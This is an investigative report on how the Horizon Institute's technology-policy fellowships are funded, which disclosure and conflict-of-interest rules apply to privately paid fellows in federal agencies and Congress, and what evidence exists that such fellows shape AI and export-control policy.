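Open Philanthropy planned to pay some of the first fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and others through a think tank or partner organisation. The choice depended mainly on what the host required, since the legal rules on outside pay differ between offices. Good Ventures' tax return lists fellowship payments that appear to reflect this arrangement: $92,000 to the Brookings Institution, $45,000 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, $27,472 to the Center for Democracy and Technology, $25,907 to the Carnegie Endowment and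 $9,750 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. All five hosted members of the first cohort, although the return does not name the fellows.

Open Philanthropy also had a formal say in how long fellows stayed. Under the 2021 terms, a fellow could renew only if the host and Open Philanthropy agreed. Levine's statement covers screening, training and placement, but not renewal.

In 2022, its first year, Horizon paid its two employees, Zwetsloot and his co-founder Joan Gass, $33,750 each, according to the tax data in Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It spent $222,005 in total, gave no grants, and reported application screening as its main work. So Horizon was choosing the next cohort in its own name while the first cohort's salaries still came from elsewhere. In 2023 its spending rose to $4.2 million.

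Horizon's first board had three voting members, the two founders and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET. Horizon counted one of the three as independent. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, later listed as a board member Michael Kratsios, who was US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, so the board was no longer made up only of CSET colleagues.

"Effectively created" is a fair description of the money and institutional support, but it understates the role of Zwetsloot, who had the idea for the fellowship. The idea itself came out of his work at CSET, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded.

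### The first $11.8 million

Good Ventures followed the pilot with a much larger gift to Horizon of $11,837,990 for general support. Databases such as Grantable, which compiles grants from tax filings, date the gift to 2023 because Good Ventures' financial year ended in June 2023. Horizon's tax return puts it in 2022, when Horizon reported contributions of $11,937,990 and ended December with $11.8 million in cash.

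Horizon's total contributions exceed the Good Ventures gift by exactly $100,000. Grantable lists a $100,000 gift in 2022 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a sister organisation of the grantmaker. The two gifts therefore seem to account for all of Horizon's first-year income, with Good Ventures providing 99% of it.

Another part of the return supports this reading. US charities of Horizon's type must show broad public support, and the calculation excludes whatever a large donor gives above 2% of the total. Horizon excluded $11,599,230, which is exactly what remains of a single gift of $11,837,990 after subtracting 2% of Horizon's income.

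Horizon's accounts for its first three years show how far that money could go.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,715,985 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,876,590 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $19,945,170 |

Horizon spent about $9.7 million over the three years, $2 million less than the Good Ventures gift alone. The early programme therefore depended heavily on one couple's foundation. The gift also gave Horizon some protection from that foundation, which had already handed over several years' funding for general purposes and couldn't threaten to withhold it if a fellow gave unwelcome advice. The foundation could still decline to give again, but by the end of 2024 Horizon had enough in reserve for almost four more years at that year's rate of spending.

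Some of Horizon's spending went to other fellowship organisations. In 2023, according to Cause IQ, it gave fellowship grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, and $150,000 in general support to the AAAS. A fellow's salary may therefore pass from Good Ventures to Horizon and then through another nonprofit before it reaches the fellow.

### What donor-advised funds hide

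Horizon had always planned to find other donors, and by late 2023 it named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its supporters. The Amado Foundation's gifts, $10,000 in 2023 and $15,000 in 2024, are easy to find in tax filings. The largest newer gifts are much harder to trace to a person because they came through donor-advised funds.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity called the sponsor. The donor puts in money or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and can wait years before recommending grants to other charities. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the grants. Its tax return lists each grant's recipient and amount, but not the donor who recommended it.

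Grantable records a gift to Horizon of $7,527,232 from National Philanthropic Trust in 2024, and one of $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable. Both are large sponsors of donor-advised funds, so the money could have come from two donors or dozens. The donors could be new supporters with no connection to effective altruism, or they could be Moskovitz and Tuna again. If both gifts arrived in Horizon's 2024 financial year, they made up about 83% of its income.

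Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2023 rules out only a small part of that last possibility. The foundation answered "No" when asked whether it had given to a donor-advised fund over which it, or people closely connected to it, had advisory rights. That answer doesn't cover later years, or accounts that Moskovitz and Tuna might have funded personally.

Grantable lists a third large sum for 2022, $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another sponsor, but it doesn't match the contributions Horizon reported. The two gifts from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund already account for all of Horizon's contributions that year. The sum doesn't fit into 2023 either, because Horizon reported contributions of only $3,930,916. Grantable's grants for 2022 to 2024 total $30.1 million, more than the $29.4 million Horizon reported as income from all sources,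 including investments. The community foundation may have attached conditions that delayed part of the money, or a filing or the data may contain a mistake. Cause IQ lists the same sum, but it draws on the same kind of filings and so doesn't settle the matter. Until someone explains the mismatch, the $6.5 million is weak evidence of what Horizon received.

The gifts that Grantable dates to 2023 total only $140,000, excluding the Good Ventures money that belongs in 2022. That leaves about $3.8 million of Horizon's contributions for the year without an identifiable source. Some may have come from individuals, who don't publish lists of their gifts. The Lonsdale fund is also missing from Grantable's list of 11 givers, which would be expected if it were an account at a sponsor.

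Horizon's tax returns can't fill these gaps. A charity reports its large donors to the tax authorities but can withhold their names from the public copy, as Horizon did on its 2022 return. The Good Ventures gift is public because private foundations must list their grants. Cause IQ added that $11.8 million gift to its database in August 2024, some 20 months after Horizon received it. When Politico asked in October 2023, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer a question about Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's current funding.

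Based on the filings, Good Ventures provided about 40% of Horizon's reported income from 2022 to 2024. This is a minimum estimate of the share that came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Their total share could be higher, but nobody outside Horizon and the sponsors can calculate it from public documents.

Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a website about charitable funding. Its 2022 return is consistent with this, since it reported no government grants and no income from selling services. The claim about corporate money is harder to check for later years, when most of the money came through sponsors of donor-advised funds, because companies can open such funds too. The rule also allows Horizon to accept gifts from individuals who made their fortunes in technology, as Moskovitz did.

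Horizon has a separate fundraising policy on donors' motives. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. Horizon may well know who recommended the gifts it receives through sponsors, and could apply the policy to those gifts, but the offices that take its fellows can't tell from the tax filings whether it has.

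## What do the law and the ethics rules allow, and what must be disclosed?

American law lets a private organisation pay someone who works in a public office, but the conditions depend on the office. Federal agencies can take on such people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The House and the Senate have their own ethics rules on fellows, and only the Senate's rules require a public report of who pays. None of these rules makes a placement programme name its donors, so the public may know who employs a fellow without knowing where the money came from.

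### How agencies borrow staff

Congress passed the 1970 Act mainly to help federal, state and local governments lend each other staff. But most of the 3,996 agreements agencies made in the five years to 1988 were with colleges and universities, according to *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

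Some nonprofits have also qualified since 1978. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires that one of a nonprofit's principal functions be to offer professional advisory, research, educational or development services, or related services, to governments or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon could plausibly qualify through its training. The host agency decides after looking at the nonprofit's founding documents, tax status and description of its work. It doesn't have to ask for a list of donors. One agency's approval is permanent, and every other agency can rely on it.

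The work has to benefit both the agency and the home employer. An assignment can last two years, and the agency head can extend it for two more. The borrowed person either receives a temporary federal appointment, with federal pay, or comes "on detail" and remains an employee of the home organisation. The agency can repay the home employer for all, some or none of a detailee's salary, so a nonprofit can lawfully lend someone to an agency free of charge. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advises in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that whichever side benefits more should bear more of the cost.

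Some of OPM's other conditions fit badly with a fellowship. A person must have worked for the home employer in a career position for at least 90 days before the assignment starts, and the agreement should guarantee a comparable job to return to. But Horizon normally starts paying fellows when their placements begin and offers them a fixed term. Its published timetable doesn't explain how its agency fellows would meet these conditions, though another nonprofit may formally employ some of them, or an agency may use a different legal route.

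OPM also tells agencies not to use the Act for career changes or to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment. Horizon exists partly to help people into government careers. The Washington Examiner describes a Horizon fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, who received an offer to stay in government. If the fellow was there under the Act, a permanent offer from the bureau would have gone against OPM's guidance, but the article gives neither the terms of the offer nor the legal basis for the placement.

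### Conflict-of-interest law in the agencies

People on assignment are subject to the main criminal conflict-of-interest laws that cover regular federal employees. They must also follow the executive branch's general standards of conduct, as Cusick (2006) told agency ethics officials in *Publication of final rule to clarify the status of IPA detailees*.

Section 209 of the federal criminal code bars federal employees from taking a private salary for their government work. The part of the U.S. Code that applies this rule to detailees, who are on loan to an agency from an outside employer, is written on the assumption that their home employer will keep paying them. The natural reading is that the home employer may pay a fellow's ordinary salary, but nobody else may add to it. A donor would therefore take a serious legal risk by sending a bonus directly to a fellow at the Commerce Department,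 but not by giving the same amount to the fellow's employer.

GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) explains that Section 208 bars employees from taking a substantial personal part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside organisation that employs them. A fellow employed by Horizon could not help to write an export rule for AI chips if the rule affected the fellow's own shares or Horizon's income. It probably wouldn't affect Horizon's income. It might affect a company in which one of Horizon's donors has invested, but the law as GAO describes it treats only the employer's financial interests as the fellow's, not those of the employer's donors. A donor's wish for stricter export controls is not a financial interest.

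Section 208 strongly protects against a company lending the government an employee who then helps award that company a contract, but it offers little protection against a foundation that wants to change policy and has nothing to gain financially.

After an assignment ends, former detailees may not try to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a specific case, such as a contract, that they worked on substantially as officials. Department of Energy officials told GAO that such restrictions had led some candidates to turn down assignments.

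The public can see very little of this system. Detailees have to file public financial disclosure reports only if they occupy certain kinds of position, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Application of the Financial Disclosure Requirements to Detailees* (2002). Someone whose duties were created for one project generally doesn't have to file one. The agency may ask for a confidential report instead, which helps its ethics officials but isn't available to the public.

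The government doesn't know how many people it has borrowed from outside organisations. GAO found that OPM's data were incomplete and that the Defense Department could not tell whether some of its branches had any assignments. The numbers GAO could establish were small. DARPA, which has hosted Horizon fellows, began only 33 incoming assignments from all outside organisations between 2016 and 2020, so a handful of fellows from one programme would be a noticeable share. Agencies usually found people through existing relationships and did not advertise the posts.

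GAO recommended that OPM collect complete data. OPM refused, partly because GAO had found the agencies' own records generally accurate, according to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022). That is a weak reason, because records scattered across agencies don't show how many people a single nonprofit has placed. In 2017 the National Science Foundation's inspector general called for better conflict-of-interest controls on borrowed staff, and in 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general reported that the agency couldn't accurately count its employees on assignment.

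### Does the Act cover Congress?

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the 1970 Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and the Washington Examiner later repeated the claim. It appears to be wrong for the offices where congressional fellows work. The U.S. Code's list of bodies that can receive people under the Act includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices.

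Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, OPM can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. But a senator's personal office is not obviously similar to the Congressional Budget Office, and the ethics committees of both chambers base their permission for fellows on the chambers' own rules. Press reports have mistakenly placed congressional fellows under the Act, which matters because the criminal conflict-of-interest laws apply to people assigned under it. A reader of those reports would think that sections 208 and 209 apply to a congressional fellow as they do to a fellow at the Pentagon. In Congress the main safeguards are ethics rules, which members largely enforce themselves.

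### The House

In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supports official work. A commission had concluded that private interests should not pay for the House's official business. The House's ethics committee soon extended the ban to free labour, because a donated employee is worth as much to an office as the money to hire one. The committee exempted fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and do not give special interests an undue advantage.

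Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a fellowship's sponsor must be independent of the congressional office and should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members can choose their fellows, but neither they nor their staff can raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own office. The office should not give a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge.

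In one of the manual's examples, a pharmaceutical company pays one of its scientists to spend a year with the House Science Committee. This is allowed if she doesn't work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. That condition is easy to apply to a drug company, whose interests are mostly financial. It's much less clear what would benefit Horizon, which sells nothing and takes no policy positions. Its donors may care a great deal about an AI bill, but the manual does not say whether a fellow counts as affiliated with the sponsor's donors.

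Enforcement is also weak. The House expects paid fellows to follow its code of conduct, but concedes that it technically cannot enforce its rules against non-employees. Responsibility falls on the member, and the committee has acted against members who let outsiders do staff work. In one case around 2000, a member admitted that a former chief of staff had kept managing the member's schedule for 18 months after resigning. The cases in the manual all involve volunteers or outside advisers, so they give little guidance on fellows from established programmes.

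### The Senate

The Senate has a similar ban and exception for education. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship qualifies, so the person who gains a free member of staff also judges whether the arrangement is mainly for the fellow's benefit.

Programmes' advertisements show how generously offices can interpret this rule. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, fellows will perform duties similar to those of other congressional staff. The Federation of American Scientists expects a congressional fellow to help advance legislation and represent the member at meetings, though it also provides professional development. People can learn a lot by doing real work, so these duties don't break the rule by themselves. But if an office takes a fellow because it has nobody else who understands AI, it is hard to argue that the fellow gains more than the office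 does.

The Senate's conflict-of-interest rule is stricter than the House's. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose pay comes mainly from a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. This wording covers the original source of the money as well as the fellow's immediate employer. Good Ventures provided almost all of Horizon's income in 2022, so there was a serious argument that the rule applied to Horizon's early Senate fellows.

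Whether it kept them away from AI policy depends on what "interest" means, which the committee's guidance does not define. If the word covers only financial interests, fellows could do most AI work, except perhaps on bills that affect companies in which the donor has invested. If it also covers policy interests, a fellow whose funder wanted to reduce the risks of AI could hardly work on AI at all. That reading would also cause problems for many older fellowships, since organisations usually sponsor fellows in fields they care about.

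The Senate also requires more paperwork. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If an outside source pays someone for more than four weeks' work, the supervisor must report the source and the amount or rate of pay when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves. Only people who normally work less than eight hours a week are exempt. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) tells offices to file the reports with the Office of Public Records.

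Fellows who earn enough ($150,160 in 2025) must also disclose their personal finances. A standard Horizon fellow's pay for 2027 is just below that threshold, even including the money for benefits, while a senior Horizon fellow's is well above it. *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* gives the pay of TechCongress's senior fellows as $96,720, which is also below the threshold. Most fellows can therefore work on technology bills without publicly disclosing any technology shares they own.

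The Senate code still restricts what fellows can do. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* says that staff may not knowingly use their position to advance legislation if a principal purpose is to benefit themselves financially. Committee staff who earn more than $25,000 and serve for more than 90 days must also sell substantial holdings that their committee's actions may directly affect, unless they get written permission to keep them. The Senate treats a fellow's outside pay as if it were a Senate salary, so the requirement to sell should apply to full-time fellows on a committee. It does not apply to fellows in a senator's personal office.

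### What a citizen can find out

The table covers what the rules make public. Programmes often publish more than they have to.

| Host | Fellow's name | Who pays | The payer's donors | Issues worked on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate office or committee | Yes, in a public filing | Yes, with the amount or rate | No | Not specifically required |
| House office or committee | No filing in the ethics manual | No filing in the ethics manual | No | No |
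| Federal agency | Only for the few who file public financial reports | In a written agreement that the agency keeps | No | Goals appear in the same agreement |
| Think tank | No | No | No | No |

A citizen can use the Freedom of Information Act to request a copy of an agency's assignment agreement, but would usually need to know about the assignment first. The Act doesn't apply to Congress.

Voluntary disclosure fills many of the gaps. TechCongress publishes its fellows' names, offices and subjects, including those of a 2026 fellow who works on AI, antitrust and surveillance for the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Horizon has also published fellows' names and previous jobs on its website. This makes fellows fairly easy to find, but only while the programmes choose to publish. In every row of the table, donors are the hardest to identify, especially when the money comes through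 a donor-advised fund.

### One fellow in a Senate office

In October 2023 a Horizon AI fellow was in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had recently proposed that the government license companies that develop advanced AI. A citizen researching the fellow at the time could have learned the following.

The fellow's name was easy to find because Horizon's website carried a biography, which also showed that the fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The Senate filing should have given the source and amount of the fellow's pay. If Horizon had sent the money through another nonprofit, as it did with some fellowship grants that year, the filing might have listed only that nonprofit.

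Finding Horizon's donors took more work. Open Philanthropy's first grant was public, but the much larger gift from Good Ventures was not yet in one of the main nonprofit databases. The fellow's subject was AI, but Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and the filing rules did not specifically require that disclosure.

The fellow's own finances were probably private as well. Most Horizon fellows' salaries in 2023 were well below the Senate's disclosure threshold, which was already $132,552 in 2021. The public therefore could not check whether the fellow still had a financial stake in OpenAI. The rule against using a Senate post for personal gain still applied, but enforcing it would have depended on the fellow and the office.

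Whether the fellow should work on the licensing bill also depends on what counts as an "interest". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, another AI company that licensing would have affected, and had promised to give any returns to charity. Someone who thinks that promise removes the financial conflict would let the fellow work on the bill, unless they also count Open Philanthropy's well-known concern about advanced AI as an interest.

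### Four possible remedies

Naming the ultimate donors would be the simplest change. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure in 2023. The Senate could add a line to its form naming anyone who has provided more than, say, 10% of the sponsor's income over the past three years, including through a donor-advised fund. Supervisors already file the form every quarter, so the extra work would be small. The House would first have to create a form.

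Some donors would object to losing their privacy, and a few may be anonymous even to the sponsor. The sponsor could then report that it doesn't know who they are, which would be useful to the host office. Disclosure wouldn't stop a donor from having influence. But the Senate already restricts fellows who depend mainly on one funder, and offices need to know who the funders are to apply that rule properly. Public documents don't show whether most of Horizon's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

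Tim Stretton has urged recusal, which would go further by keeping fellows out of every subject in which their funder has a policy interest. This would defeat the purpose of Horizon's programme. In 2023, a Horizon fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biosecurity, which was also one of Open Philanthropy's priorities, so that fellow would have had to stop, as would the AI fellows. Lobbyists could still have sent draft laws to the same offices, because Senate rules let outside organisations offer legislative language.

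A narrower rule would make more sense. Fellows could stay out of bills that would clearly affect a company in which a major donor has a large stake, and bills that a major donor is campaigning for. That would probably have kept Blumenthal's fellow away from licensing but left Young's fellow free to work on biosecurity. The rule would depend on donor disclosure, and someone other than the host office would have to decide doubtful cases.

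Pooled funding would combine money from many donors, so that no fellow depended on any one of them and a donor's threat to withdraw would be less powerful. Its value depends on who joins, since ten donors with the same view of AI could still fill a programme with people who suit them. The Senate's rule already addresses part of this problem by treating a single industry like a single company. A limit on each donor's share would help, but new programmes would find it hard to meet. Horizon, for example, could not have started as it did under a 20% limit.

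The fourth remedy is for the public to pay. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. Hiring one technical specialist for each of the 535 members of Congress at Horizon's standard salary of $130,000 would cost about $70 million a year before benefits. A shared office would be cheaper. Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. The office is still on the list of bodies that can borrow staff under the 1970 Act, so privately paid experts could work there too if Congress revived it without changing the law.

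A publicly funded programme can attract plenty of applicants and still fail to place them. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that 634 people applied to a government scheme that let its cybersecurity staff spend time at other agencies, but only eight completed an assignment. That scheme moved existing employees, which is a different task from hiring new experts.

### Representative Moran's AI fellow

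Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is trying something close to the public option. In October 2026 he was recruiting an AI fellow for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that no other House member appears to have directly recruited someone to work only on AI. In most offices, an aide covers AI along with several other subjects and relies on committee staff for technical knowledge. Moran has less access to their help because he does not sit on the committees most relevant to major AI bills. He has already introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches.

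Irwin does not report who will pay the fellow. Direct recruitment suggests that the money may come from Moran's official allowance, but the title "fellow" is also consistent with an outside sponsor. If the House pays, the fellow will be an employee fully bound by its ethics rules, and the salary will appear in the House's published spending records. If a nonprofit pays, Moran can still choose the person, but he can't raise the money, and the sponsor must be independent of his office. No rule in the ethics manual will require him to name the sponsor publicly. Moran sits on the House Ethics Committee, so he is probably familiar with these rules.

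## Do the fellows change policy, and does the effect last?

Congressional staff influence policy mainly by giving legislators time and knowledge they lack. Political scientists have found signs of this influence, but the effects they measure are small and hard to separate from politicians' tendency to hire people who agree with them. Nobody appears to have measured what privately paid fellows add. The programmes mostly publish figures about careers, and the best-documented case of influence on AI policy involves former staff of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, who were not fellows.

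### Free help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that this is because they are mostly doing free work for these allies. This is a simpler explanation than persuasion, which allies don't need, or vote-buying, for which the sums seem too small. By one estimate, farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their campaign contributions by only $180.

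In their model, a legislative office divides limited effort between one issue, such as AI, and everything else it cares about. The legislator's aims stay the same, but the lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and labour that let the office do more to advance them.

Suppose an office has 100 hours a week for legislative work, 10 of them spent on AI, and an outside group lends it a fellow for 40 hours. If the office divides its time in the same proportions as before, as Hall and Deardorff assume for this simple kind of gift, AI gets only 4 of the extra hours. An office that already spent half its time on AI would give it 20. If the fellow works only on AI, the first office can still move its own aide's 10 hours to other subjects, in which case its work on AI grows by 30 hours rather than 40. A group that wants progress on AI does best to help the offices that care about it most.

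Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying in practice works more like a matching grant, because only a legislator can introduce a bill or bargain with colleagues. To use a lobbyist's idea for an amendment, the member has to tell an aide to drop something else. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose argument appears in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), worries that free help is available for some causes and not others. Legislators then spend more time on the parts of their agenda that people with money also support, he argues, even though nobody has taken a bribe.

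Hall and Deardorff's model fits placement programmes fairly well. A fellow is extra labour, and an office that takes an AI fellow probably cares about AI already. A new AI policy fellow told Washington and Lee University that the job would involve pitching members ideas for "legislation, letters or hearings". If Hall and Deardorff are right, a fellow's influence should appear in that work rather than in votes, since a legislator who already agrees would vote the same way without the fellow.

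They also predict that lobbyists will favour allies who are well placed to get things done. In October 2023, the three senators who led on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can easily find out what a group wants, because most groups testify in public and publish their positions. This assumption fits Horizon less well, because Horizon takes no positions and much of its later money came through donor-advised funds. A host office therefore has less information to check whether it shares the donors' aims.

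### Measuring what staff do

Some of the best evidence on staff influence comes from aides who changed jobs. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) used employment records for House members' personal offices from 1997 to 2010. They treated two members as linked if the same aide had worked for both in the current Congress or the previous two, and tested whether linked members were more alike than characteristics such as party, seniority and district would predict.

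Their model is y = Xβ + ρWy + ε, where y is the members' scores, X their other characteristics, W the links between them and ε whatever the model leaves unexplained. If the average score of a member's linked colleagues rises by one point, the member's own predicted score rises by ρ points. The table gives the estimates of ρ, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Aides who create the links | Effectiveness at advancing bills | Voting record |
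|---|---|---|
| Senior staff, such as chiefs of staff | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) |
| Senior and policy staff | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Members who had shared a senior aide had more similar records of advancing bills, and members who had shared any senior or policy aide voted more alike. Both effects are small. The average score for effectiveness at advancing bills is about 1, and a member can expect to gain only about 0.06 points if the colleagues who shared a senior aide with them score 1.5 points higher.

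Even that may overstate the influence, because aides may look for a new boss who resembles the old one. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan linked members who would share a senior aide only in the future, before the aide could have carried anything from one office to the other. The estimate for effectiveness was 0.027, which was not reliably different from zero but was more than half the size of the original. Montgomery and Nyhan accept that their results probably reflect both influence and selection.

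A Horizon fellow is usually newer to Congress than the aides in this study and may stay for only a year. Experience seems to matter, since *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites a positive correlation between the combined experience of an office's staff and the member's legislative record. Fellows may therefore have more influence several years into a career than during the fellowship. But a fellow could also have a large effect on one technical bill that nobody else in the office understands, and an average over hundreds of votes might not show it.

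Sudden staff cuts that hit some offices and spare others would give a cleaner test. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes one from 1995, when the House abolished its legislative service organisations, groups of members that had their own staff. The research compares the leaders of those groups before and after they lost that staff. TechCongress has had several times more interested offices than fellows, so a researcher could do a similar study comparing the offices that got a fellow with those that wanted one and didn't.

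Staff can also mislead the people they advise. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 congressional offices in August 2016. They asked the aides to guess what share of people in their state or district supported each of five policies, and compared their guesses with estimates from large polls. About 91% of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

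Aides whose own views differed from their constituents' made larger errors. So did aides who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with unions and mass-membership groups. Responses to an indirect question, designed to hide individual answers, suggested that about 45% of the aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave money to their boss. Only 9.6% of the invited aides took part, but those who did resembled senior congressional staff in most respects other than party.

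Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not measure whether these errors affected policy, but their results are a reason to care who advises a legislator. Someone who has spent years worrying about AI or pandemics may overestimate how many voters share the worry, and the legislator may have no district poll to correct the mistake.

### What the placement figures count

Horizon reports a near-perfect matching rate and says 90% of its alumni are in policy or government roles. It also reports that its programmes had together helped more than 150 people into policy roles by the end of 2025.

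It is hard to find out how many people these figures cover. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job notice from January, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 who were still training or looking for a host. In the same notice, Horizon credits the fellowship with helping more than 100 experts fill vital roles, which seems to include some who had not started yet. The 90% figure covers only alumni, not fellows still in placements. In a 2025 notice on the jobs site Rise, Horizon described the group as "dozens of alumni". If there were 50 alumni, 90% would be 45 people.

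The matching rate also depends on whom Horizon counts. It was 100% in the January notice and "nearly 100%" in the July call that Binghamton University published. One or two members of the 35-person cohort may have failed to find a host. The figure may also exclude people who dropped out during training.

The total of 150 is even harder to interpret because it combines very different kinds of help. A fellow receives training, a salary and introductions, while someone who used Horizon's advice or headhunting service may have received much less. Horizon's part-time programme, the Career Accelerator, had served just over 60 people in its first two cohorts and committed about $400,000 in grants to them.

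None of these figures measures whether fellows change policy. According to the January notice, the "core goal" of both the fellowship and the Accelerator is to maximise the number of career transitions into technology policy, and retention is a sensible measure of that. But retention counts an alumna who spends ten years in an agency without changing anything as a success, while excluding one who fixes a bad bill and then joins a company. A think tank job also counts as a policy role, so a fellow could count as a success without ever working in government.

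Even as a measure of careers, the 90% needs a comparison group. Horizon selects people who want to work in policy, and many of them might have got there anyway. To estimate how many, Horizon could track the applicants who reached the last round and narrowly missed a place. If 70% of them were working in policy two years later, the fellowship would have added about 20 careers for every 100 fellows. It might also have helped other fellows start sooner. La Follette School quotes one Accelerator participant who had expected the move into policy to take years but made it within months.

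Founders Pledge based its recommendation of Horizon on interviews with several current and former fellows and with other people in Washington policy. All the fellows it interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. At the time, every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers, and it did not try to estimate the effect on policy.

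The interviews are some evidence that Horizon made a difference, since fellows know what they would otherwise have done. But the fellows had reason to overstate its effect, because they were talking to a donor's adviser about the programme that paid their salaries.

### Fellows and export controls

Several Horizon fellows have worked on or near the export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China. The public evidence is mostly about which offices they worked in. Showing that a fellow changed policy would require evidence of what the fellow contributed and some reason to think the result would otherwise have been different.

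Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and nothing published shows that the fellow did.

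This is weak evidence of influence. Banks was already a critic of China, so the fellow would not have had to persuade him. He is the kind of ally that Hall and Deardorff describe. The fellow could still have helped his office write the bill sooner or better. In any case, Congress left the bill out of the final defence act that December.

The evidence is a little better for two other fellows, because Horizon's own profiles describe what they did. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, worked on "supporting export controls", and the other, at the Commerce Department, studied whether such controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biotechnology. Both later received offers to stay in government. This shows they worked on the subject and their hosts valued them, but the descriptions quoted by the Washington Examiner don't identify a rule or bill that either fellow changed.

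The committee also had other help. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* includes someone who worked on export controls for the committee's majority staff. If one programme had not supplied a fellow for this work, another might have.

The clearest direct contribution by a fellow was to the COVID response rather than to AI policy. The early fellow who worked on free tests and masks helped carry out a policy that others had already chosen.

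### CSET and the October 2022 chip controls

CSET, which Open Philanthropy largely funded, is a stronger case. Jason Matheny, its founding director, took a senior White House post on technology and national security in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, the lead author of a September 2020 CSET paper on open-source intelligence, became senior director for technology at the National Security Council. Saif Khan, who had written CSET's studies of AI chips and their supply chain, also joined the council's staff.

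On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced new controls that stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American companies from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted China's access to what it needed to make such chips itself. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* calls the controls a landmark in relations between the two countries. A week earlier, at a Brookings (2022) discussion of technology and China, the host introduced Chhabra as someone who had worked on many of the relevant White House policies.

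This evidence is stronger than the evidence about Banks's fellow because the former CSET staff held official posts with responsibility for the subject. Before entering government, Khan had also argued for restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment, and the administration then did so. But there is no public record of who drafted the controls or how the arguments inside the government went.

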